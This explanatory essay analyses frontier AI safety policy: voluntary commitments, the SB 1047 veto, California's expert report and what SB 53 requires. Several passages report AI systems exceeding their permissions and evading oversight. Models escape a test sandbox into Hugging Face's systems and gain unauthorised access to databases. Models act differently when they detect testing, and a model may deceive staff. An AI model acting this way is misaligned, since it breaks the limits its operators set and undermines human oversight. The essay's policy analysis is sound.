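A company loses the most by keeping a promise to hold back a dangerous model when the model is valuable and a rival is close behind. Critics of voluntary commitments argue that no company will accept that loss if it can't trust its rivals to do the same.

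An invented example shows when trust matters. Two companies each have a model that exceeds their safety threshold, and each can wait for better safeguards or release now. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars, and the rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 5 | 1 |
| Company releases | 8 | 3 |

Each company earns more by releasing, whether its rival waits ($8 billion against $5 billion) or releases ($3 billion against $1 billion). Both therefore release and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had waited. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because a company that is certain its rival will wait still gains $3 billion by releasing. A penalty of more than $3 billion for breaking the promise, in fines or lost business, would make waiting the better choice in both cases. If outsiders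 notice only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed $6 billion. Publishing safety rules and test results could help by making breaches easier to notice.

Now suppose that the company earns only 4 by releasing alone, because customers dislike its recklessness. Waiting is then better if the rival waits (5 against 4), but releasing is better if the rival releases (3 against 1). The company should wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will. Reliable verification might be enough to provide that confidence, without any penalty. This is harder when some companies have not joined the commitments. If a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all five wait is only 59%, which is too low if a single release is enough to make waiting the worse choice.

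It is hard to know which example is closer to reality. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for AI regulation by July 2026, and that all three plans included independent testing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in early December the three companies called on the same day for strict limits. One would expect this from companies that would accept restraint if their rivals had to as well. But a company gives up little by asking for rules, so one that merely wanted to look responsible might do the same.

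There is also some direct evidence that companies can fail to keep their promises. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release, a commitment specific enough for the testers to tell whether it had been met. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided this access in late April 2024.

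### From promises to law

Defenders of the commitments can accept most of this criticism, because a promise that fails to restrain companies may still serve as a draft for a law. Several supporters of the Seoul text expected regulation as well. In the UK government's announcement, Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

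The later laws drew on the companies' practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, notes that legislation uses such documents as a source and point of reference. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a document of the same kind, and its opening findings state that major developers had already done so voluntarily. This made the duty easier to defend, since companies that had already written such a document could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

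It is less clear how much of this the Seoul summit caused. Anthropic had published its scaling policy before Bletchley, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, so the summits spread an existing practice. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, which fits the February deadline. But some companies may have been preparing for the EU's code of practice and SB 53, which were also being developed that year.

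Unlike the commitments, a law can bind developers that never signed them and penalise those that break their own rules. But a law modelled on the Seoul commitments can also have the same main weakness, which is that each company decides for itself how much risk is too much.

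## The argument from risk factors to transparency and reporting duties

California's legislature first tried, through SB 1047, to stop AI companies from deciding for themselves how much risk is too much. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. The case for SB 53 grew out of Newsom's reasons for the veto and an expert report he then commissioned.

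### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California State Assembly, before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut down the whole system. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and make reasonable efforts to prevent it. The bill also included an outcome duty, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

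An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards. If a model caused a death or property damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

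Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large model doing something trivial would have faced the same strict standards as one making critical decisions with sensitive data. Newsom wanted a law based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed that month. But he agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

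The first objection also applies to SB 53, which selects models by training compute and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Newsom could probably accept this in 2025 because poorly chosen thresholds do less harm when the duties are lighter. The developer of a harmless model covered by SB 53 has to do some paperwork, whereas SB 1047 might have required an audit and delayed the model's release.

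In an earlier analysis, the California State Assembly interpreted the veto as a response to the evidence dilemma. Newsom's message includes both sides of the dilemma, though not the phrase itself. A government that acts early may impose safeguards that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits, it may be too late to prevent the harm after a sudden jump in capabilities.

### The expert report and its cases from other industries

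Newsom asked three academics to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17. The report took no position on any bill. It proposed resolving the evidence dilemma by adopting policies that produce evidence. A state that can't yet tell which safeguards are right can still require companies to reveal what they know, and use that information to write better rules later.

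They supported this with historical examples. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still stressed uncertainty in public, and they successfully lobbied to limit the first American warning label, in 1966, to a single line. Much of what they knew became public through lawsuits, which they settled in 1998 for payments of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Oil companies followed a similar course. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company described such projections as speculative.

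The third case concerns timing. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976, when the internet's precursor served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet was a commercial service, its insecure design was too widespread to replace.

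Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models, which tobacco companies never did. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the industries' motives may differ. They also chose tobacco and oil as cases in which concealment did great damage, so the examples show that companies with private knowledge of a danger can mislead the public for decades, but not how often companies do so. Tobacco companies also knew that their product was killing people, whereas an AI developer usually has less conclusive evidence, such as a test result suggesting that its next model might help a novice make a weapon.

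The group's advice amounts to "trust but verify." Developers understand their models best, so the state should rely on their expertise, but outsiders should be able to check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure in five areas: how companies acquire training data, their safety practices, their security practices, their testing before release, and how people use the models after release. They cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, in which the average openness score was 47% on risks, 31% on measures against those risks, and 15% on the effects of models in use.

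For verification, they suggested legal protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for independent researchers, because companies can use their terms of service to ban or sue people who test a model's safety. They also recommended a government incident-reporting system. It would start with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones, and would combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

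### The argument in five steps

No single official document sets out the whole argument that connects risk factors to these duties. Its parts appear in the International AI Safety Reports, the California report and the legislative record, and fit together as follows:

1. Several grave hazards share conditions that make them more likely or more severe.
2. One of these conditions is information asymmetry, and a law can act on it.
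3. Governments know too little to prescribe specific safeguards for frontier models.
4. Compulsory disclosure and reporting narrow the information gap at modest cost.
5. These duties are therefore worth having whichever hazard proves largest.

The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report by thirteen authors with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law produces evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Its writers are not neutral on the idea, since Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, and Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53.

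### Whether the hazards share one condition

A critic of the first premise could say that "information asymmetry" is one name for several different problems. With biological weapons, the developer may have test results that the government lacks. With loss of control, the developer may also lack the information, since models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use. Requiring developers to share what they know would help with the weapons risk but do little about loss of control.

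The critic is right that the gap differs between hazards, but one document can still narrow several gaps. Bommasani and colleagues note that in February 2025 OpenAI reported "medium" risk in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and the model's ability to act without human oversight. A duty to publish such assessments covers all three. Officials also benefit from learning that a developer cannot rule out a risk, as Anthropic could not when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that spring. The premise therefore holds if it means that information about these hazards can reach the public through the same channel, even though the amount of information varies.

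### What a law can make companies reveal

A harder problem for the second premise is that a developer partly controls what it finds out. If a company must publish bad test results, it has a reason to run fewer tests or choose easier ones. It can also bury an important result in a long document. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency is not enough by itself and that developers alone can't fully understand a technology this new, so they propose letting outsiders examine models too. Thousands of independent researchers can test a model for dangers that its developer missed or preferred not to find, and employees can reveal what the developer leaves out of its published account. These checks answer the objection only if the law includes them.

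SB 53 includes some of them. It protects employees who work on the most serious risks and lets members of the public report incidents. But legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which therefore don't cover outside testers hired by a developer. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

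Ziosi and co-authors, by contrast, describe an approach that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". ARI's description fits the enacted law better, because the power to receive documents about models does not include the power to inspect them. The Carnegie paper comes close to conceding this when it says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### Hazards that governments already understand

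The third premise is the most vulnerable, because governments know enough to control some hazards directly. Screening DNA orders requires no special knowledge of AI. Laws can ban fake sexual images of real people, a harm for which there is already clear evidence. The California report's own examples of successful regulation also support this objection. Building codes in California set a maximum height of 7.5 inches for a stair. Regulators evaluate pesticides through toxicity studies. Seat belts, which the United States required in new cars from 1968, save an estimated 8,900 lives a year. In all three cases, the government set specific requirements rather than only making companies describe their safety practices.

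The reply is that officials knew what to require, because they could measure a stair and test a seat belt in a crash. For frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues say there is clear evidence of harms such as fraud, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations, but they call the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unclear though growing. In 2025, some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months. But building codes also took a great deal of trial and error, and incident reports are a way to record the errors.

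This refutes the strong objection that specific controls make disclosure unnecessary. A weaker objection remains, since a state can screen DNA orders and also require disclosure. The premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that governments know too little to prescribe a complete set of safeguards for the most serious hazards of frontier models.

Even the narrower premise weakens over time. In November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors wrote that dangers once hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns", citing models that had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If disclosure works as its defenders hope, officials should eventually learn enough to write specific rules, and their ignorance will no longer justify stopping at disclosure.

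### The cost of narrowing the gap

Bommasani and colleagues give two reasons to expect transparency and reporting duties to cost little. Developers already produce much of the information for their own use, so publishing it adds little expense. A company pays for an incident report only when it has an incident.

Business groups disputed this. The California State Assembly quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also warned that the confidential risk summaries large developers must send to the state could create a security risk, because hackers or foreign governments might steal them.

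Reporting duties also cost the government money. Estimates put the cost of a federal programme for mandatory cyberattack reporting in the billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to be far larger. SB 53 covers far fewer companies, so it should cost much less to administer.

Underreporting is a more serious objection than expense because it undermines the claim that the duties narrow the gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, for instance with adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better when the reporter benefits from it or has some legal protection. A developer may readily report that a hacker stole its model, but it has less reason to report that the model deceived its staff.

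The two halves of the premise also trade off against each other. Legislators limited several categories of reportable incident to events that actually caused harm, which makes the duty easier to meet but means officials learn less from it. The burden of SB 53 does look modest compared with that of SB 1047. Judging how far such duties reduce harm requires evidence from industries that have had them for longer.

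### When a report is worth its cost

Information is valuable to a regulator only if it can change a decision. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. The flaw would cause $200 million of harm, and a $30 million safeguard would prevent all of it.

Without further information, the regulator compares an expected harm of $20 million (10% of $200 million) with the safeguard's certain cost of $30 million, and does not order the safeguard. Suppose the developer must file a report that always reveals the flaw if there is one. The regulator then orders the safeguard in only 10% of cases, at an expected cost of $3 million. The report is worth $17 million ($20 million minus $3 million). If writing and reading it costs $1 million, the net gain is $16 million.

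A less reliable report can still help. If it reveals only half of all flaws and never raises a false alarm, the expected cost is $11.5 million, with $1.5 million for safeguards (5% of $30 million) and $10 million for missed flaws (5% of $200 million).

A vague report may be worthless. The safeguard pays for itself only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 15% ($30 million divided by $200 million). If the report's general language about "elevated risk" never raises the regulator's estimate above 14%, the regulator learns something but still does nothing.

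| Report | Regulator's decision | Expected cost before reporting | Net gain after $1 million for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the model alone | $20 million | – |
| Reveals every flaw | Orders the safeguard if there is a flaw | $3 million | $16 million |
| Reveals half of all flaws | Orders the safeguard if the report reveals a flaw | $11.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Vague | Leaves the model alone | $20 million | –$1 million |

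Even a perfect report is also of no direct use to a regulator who cannot order the safeguard. California's Office of Emergency Services is roughly in this position. It can review incident reports and pass them on, but it cannot order a developer to change its model. Any benefit depends on someone else's decision, such as a legislator writing a stricter law or a prosecutor opening a case. Those decisions can be valuable, but they take longer, and some of the harm may occur first.

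### A hedge or a substitute for stronger rules

The best reason to accept the fifth step is that the arithmetic above is the same whether the flaw helps someone make a virus or lets the model attack a bank. A government that focuses only on one hazard does badly if another turns out to be worse, whereas a duty to disclose is useful in both cases. But the duty covers only the hazards listed in the statute. SB 53 covers a few kinds of sudden catastrophe, so its reports would contain little about the gradual loss of jobs, even if that proved to be the largest harm.

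The main danger in accepting the conclusion is that a weak law may displace a stronger one. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies to a disclosure law at least as well as it did to SB 1047. In the tobacco case, weak federal regulation overrode the states' attempts to respond more forcefully. ARI fears a similar outcome for AI if Congress adopts SB 53 as the national standard, and quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

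In California, at least, the first year suggests otherwise. By November 2026 the state's government was recommending baseline safety standards in addition to SB 53. Ziosi and co-authors also reject the idea that disclosure is sufficient. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The argument therefore supports transparency and reporting duties as an addition to stronger rules, but gives no reason to prefer them once officials know enough to write such rules.

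### How much of the argument is in SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener announced in a press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill's new disclosure and reporting duties drew on recommendations in the California report. The California State Assembly quoted the report's tobacco passage as a reason for requiring transparency reports. The California Governor's Office (2025) also cited the report when Newsom signed the act.

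The statute contains the same evidence. Section 1 of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists findings, which give the legislature's reasons and impose no duties. In one, the legislature declares that the expert group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Several others repeat sentences from the group's report almost word for word.

The link to the official lists of risk factors is looser. Bommasani and colleagues took the evidence dilemma and the three families of harm from Bengio's international report, and Bengio reviewed their draft. But they built their case around missing information and did not go through his list of shared conditions. In the table, "documented" means the wording of a finding can be traced to the California report, and "inferred" means the match is based on similar content.

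| Finding in section 1 of SB 53 | Risk factor it echoes | Source of the wording | Match to the risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal research can create an information asymmetry with the public | Information asymmetry | Documented | Direct, since the finding names it |
| Greater transparency can advance accountability, given current information deficits | Information asymmetry | Documented | Direct |
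| Policymakers can align incentives to protect consumers and recognise good safety practice | Weak incentives | Documented | Inferred |
| Incident reporting allows monitoring of AI's effects after release | Gaps in testing before release | Documented | Inferred |
| The frontier is moving quickly, so legislation needs to track it | Slow regulation | Inferred | Inferred |
| Developers' voluntary reporting is not consistent or sufficient | Weak incentives and information asymmetry | Inferred | Inferred |

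Another finding lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Those are hazards, so the law's findings include both hazards and risk factors, as the official assessments did. The clearest risk-factor reasoning in the legislative record comes from outside the findings, where the California State Assembly wrote that the dominance of a few large companies was "compounding many of the risks" it had just described. SB 53 does little about that dominance beyond planning a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own.

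Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called the act a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". That phrase describes the parts of the report that the legislature adopted. The act used company revenue as a threshold, although the report had cautioned against general measures of company size. It also left out the safe harbour for independent researchers and did not restore the audits, so it relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report.

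## What California's SB 53 requires and which harms it covers

SB 53 gives every frontier developer a few basic duties. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have many more.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Seven basic facts | Four summaries about catastrophic risk |
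| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state regular summaries of risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | Same duty |
| False or misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | None about whether it follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging, and notice of their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
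| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency rules | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer that lies about the dangers of its model therefore violates the act but doesn't face its civil penalty. The Attorney General would have to sue under another law.

The act creates no public register of the companies it covers, and outsiders often have to estimate training compute, so they can't always tell which companies are covered. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal think tank, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. A month earlier, the San Francisco Public Press had described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law.

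### The safety framework and the duty to follow it

Suppose that a large developer's next model might help a novice make a dangerous virus. Its framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's best practices.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing whether a model has reached them. One threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work that normally takes a specialist.
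3. Applying safeguards when the tests call for them, such as filters that block questions about the virus.
4. Reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, whether by hackers or by staff.
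8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Making sure that its own organisation carries all this out.
10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

A company could cover some of these subjects in a few lines. Developers have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to a September 2025 bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A company that uses no outside testers could presumably write that it uses none.

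The July 2025 version of the bill required a description "in specific detail", but the enacted text omits that phrase. In a joint letter, business groups thanked legislators for changing the level of detail. Ziosi and co-authors list the right level of detail among the choices California still has to make as it implements the act.

The duty to comply with the framework is stronger. Before the act, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked its reputation. Now, if a framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release and the company skips the test, the Attorney General can sue. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" would be much harder to enforce, so the duty also gives companies a reason to promise less.

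A company can also change its promise. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The wording therefore appears to allow a company to drop the outside test on March 1, release the model on March 10, and publish the new framework on March 31. Readers might notice sooner, because the transparency report is due by March 10 and must summarise the risk assessments and any role outsiders played in them.

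In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without it companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Under the 30-day rule, a company can still cut back, but it must announce the change and give a reason. The act gives no state agency the power to reject that reason, so how much the rule restrains a company depends on who reads the announcement.

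### Transparency reports and internal use

The company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a smaller frontier developer, the report can be very short, with no information about how dangerous the model is. It contains the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

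A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a model card or system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

Legislators had considered requiring more. The July version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed for a hearing that month, would have required developers to disclose how much access outside testers had before release and what limits the developers placed on them. A developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk would also have had to explain why it was going ahead. That explanation might have been the most useful part of the report for outsiders, because it would have shown how the company weighed the danger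 against its reasons for release. The enacted version requires a summary of the results but no such explanation.

Transparency reports cover only models that a company makes available to others, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before any report was due. The September committee analysis gives this as a reason for a separate duty, because the most serious risks may appear well before release. Under this duty, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

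Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs companies to a secure portal for these summaries. The public can't obtain them through a records request, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. In July, the plan was for companies to publish the assessments on their websites. The change protects sensitive details, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking a company's reasoning about the models they know least about.

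Because the law requires a summary of "any" assessment of risk from internal use, a company that has made no such assessment has nothing to summarise. It still can't safely ignore the risk, since its framework must describe how it assesses that risk and it must then follow the framework.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 contains no such power, though the five-year rule preserves the evidence for a later lawsuit.

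### False statements and penalties

The ban on false statements applies to more than the required documents. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so a statement in an interview or blog post could also break the rule. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework.

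The ban exempts a company's statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model gives no useful help with viruses, and researchers later find a flaw in the test. The exception probably covers the company if it ran the test carefully and believed the result. If its own biologists had warned that the test was too easy, an executive who sincerely believed the result anyway might meet the good-faith condition but would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

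A large developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks this ban or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the act has no rule for counting a violation that continues for months. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

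### Whistleblower protection and its critics

Employees can see things a company leaves out of its published documents. The act protects employees in two layers, which many accounts treat as one.

California's existing Labor Code protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 creates new legal duties, so this protection extends to reports of suspected violations of those duties. SB 53's own whistleblower chapter adds a protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

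Suppose an accountant and a safety tester both learn that their company skipped a test its framework promised. Both are protected if they report it. Now suppose the company followed its framework, but the framework is weak and the model can help a novice make a virus. The tester is still protected for reporting the danger, but the accountant probably is not.

Covered employees may take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The act does not expressly protect them if they go to the press. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. LawAI notes that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires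 "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the act if the company identified and punished them.

If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report was a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large developer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act's lack of compensatory and punitive damages, but LawAI expects that a successful employee could recover damages under the wider Labor Code.

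The sharpest criticism concerns amendments that legislators made between September 2 and 5, 2025, days before the final vote. The July version protected all employees who reported a catastrophic risk, and also outside firms that assess such risks. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the amendments excluded thousands of staff, as well as freelancers and board members, in an industry where contractors often outnumber employees. It compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove in advance how much damage a danger would cause.

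Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower version, telling the newspaper that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Trade secrets are a weak reason for leaving out contractors, because the July version protected reports to the authorities and to the company itself, neither of which would make the information public.

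SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt, and they need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. The newspaper's comparison table is therefore wrong to list the act as offering no protection before harm occurs. The newspaper also describes the law as protecting only people in "a narrow safety role." That description omits the first layer, under which the accountant can report a broken promise.

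Rosenberg still has a point about the practical effect. An engineer who fears that a model could kill people has to judge whether more than 50 could die, and how, before knowing whether the act protects a report. LawAI, which is more favourable to the act overall, also expects this uncertainty to discourage people from reporting. Contractors have the clearest complaint, because companies hire many of them to look for these dangers.

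### The definition of catastrophic risk

Most of the duties above depend on the term "catastrophic risk", so its definition largely determines which harms the act covers. A risk must pass all five parts of the test:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion.
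- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do at least one of three listed things.

The first of these three routes is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The third is the model evading the control of its developer or user.

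The September committee analysis traces this list to a recommendation in the California report that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what older technology already made possible. For example, a search engine can point someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might guide that person through making one. For the same reason, the law excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. The public source can't be another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model's weapon advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same.

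The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could matter if the armed forces use a frontier model. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the basic definition already requires a material contribution.

The thresholds measure the size of a possible disaster, and the act sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths by helping someone release a virus, which gives an expected toll of 100 deaths. A second model, acting without supervision, is certain to cause 40 deaths in each of ten unrelated cyberattacks, or 400 in total. The second risk has four times the expected death toll, but only the first could qualify as catastrophic, because no single cyberattack kills or injures more than 50 people.

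Between July and September 2025, legislators loosened one part of the definition and tightened most of the rest:

| Element | July version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| What must cause the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
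| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding a fall in the value of equity |

### Four test cases

In the first case, a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a hospital network. The model writes the code, but the criminal reads each step, corrects mistakes and gives the next instruction. Sixty patients die, which is enough deaths in a single incident, but the second route does not apply because a human supervised the model throughout. LawAI reaches the same conclusion about any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. The third route is more naturally read as requiring the model itself to do the evading, though a lawyer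 might argue that a model whose safeguards the criminal has disabled is evading its developer's control. The July version would have covered the attack because it included assisting.

The result is less certain if the criminal chooses the hospital, starts the model and leaves it to run unattended. The act doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so a court could rule either way on whether choosing the target was enough.

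A real attack from 2026 raises the opposite problem. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only within the test. The attack seems to fit both the second and third routes, but nobody reported any deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A framework may still have to address what the attack revealed, because the definition covers the risk of a future disaster as well as one that has happened.

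In the second case, AI agents acting without supervision use fraud to steal $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft is on the list, but coverage depends on whether this is one incident or 600,000. If a single group of agents ran a coordinated campaign, the Attorney General could argue that it was one incident, citing the act's instruction that courts interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The company would reply that legislators considered the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and removed them. The company probably has the better argument. If the thefts came from unrelated agents in different months, the case for a single incident is very weak.

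In the third case, a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down an airline's computers. Repairs and destroyed data cost $300 million, and the airline's shares lose $5 billion in value. Only the $300 million counts, so the event falls below the threshold. Excluding the fall in share value makes sense because share prices can drop on a rumour and later recover, and a company would find it hard to predict which failures might frighten investors. The act still covers financial crimes, because property includes intangible property. If the model instead stole $1.5 billion worth of shares from customers' accounts, the loss would count because the customers would have lost the shares themselves as well as their value.

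The fourth case concerns a companion chatbot, which people use as a friend or partner. Suppose that over two years, 60 users in different places take their own lives after the chatbot encouraged them to. The number of deaths exceeds the threshold, but they occurred in 60 separate incidents. The chatbot did not help anyone make a weapon, and it stayed under its developer's control. Encouraging suicide is not on the list of crimes, and a prosecutor would find it very hard to present the conversations as murder or assault. Removing the single-incident rule would therefore not bring these deaths within the definition, because the chatbot's conduct would still not be covered.

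California regulates such products through other laws. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in mid-September that Newsom had already signed several new bills on chatbots. State law may therefore cover harms that SB 53 leaves out.

### General duties with a short list of triggers

None of the ten framework subjects mentions a particular hazard, such as viruses or hacking. A developer sets thresholds, tests for them, applies safeguards and guards its weights in much the same way for each hazard. To this extent the act follows the reasoning from shared risk factors, since it makes companies build one system for several dangers. Some of the benefits also extend to harms the act doesn't list. Securing weights against theft, for example, keeps them from ordinary fraudsters as well as from people who want to make a weapon.

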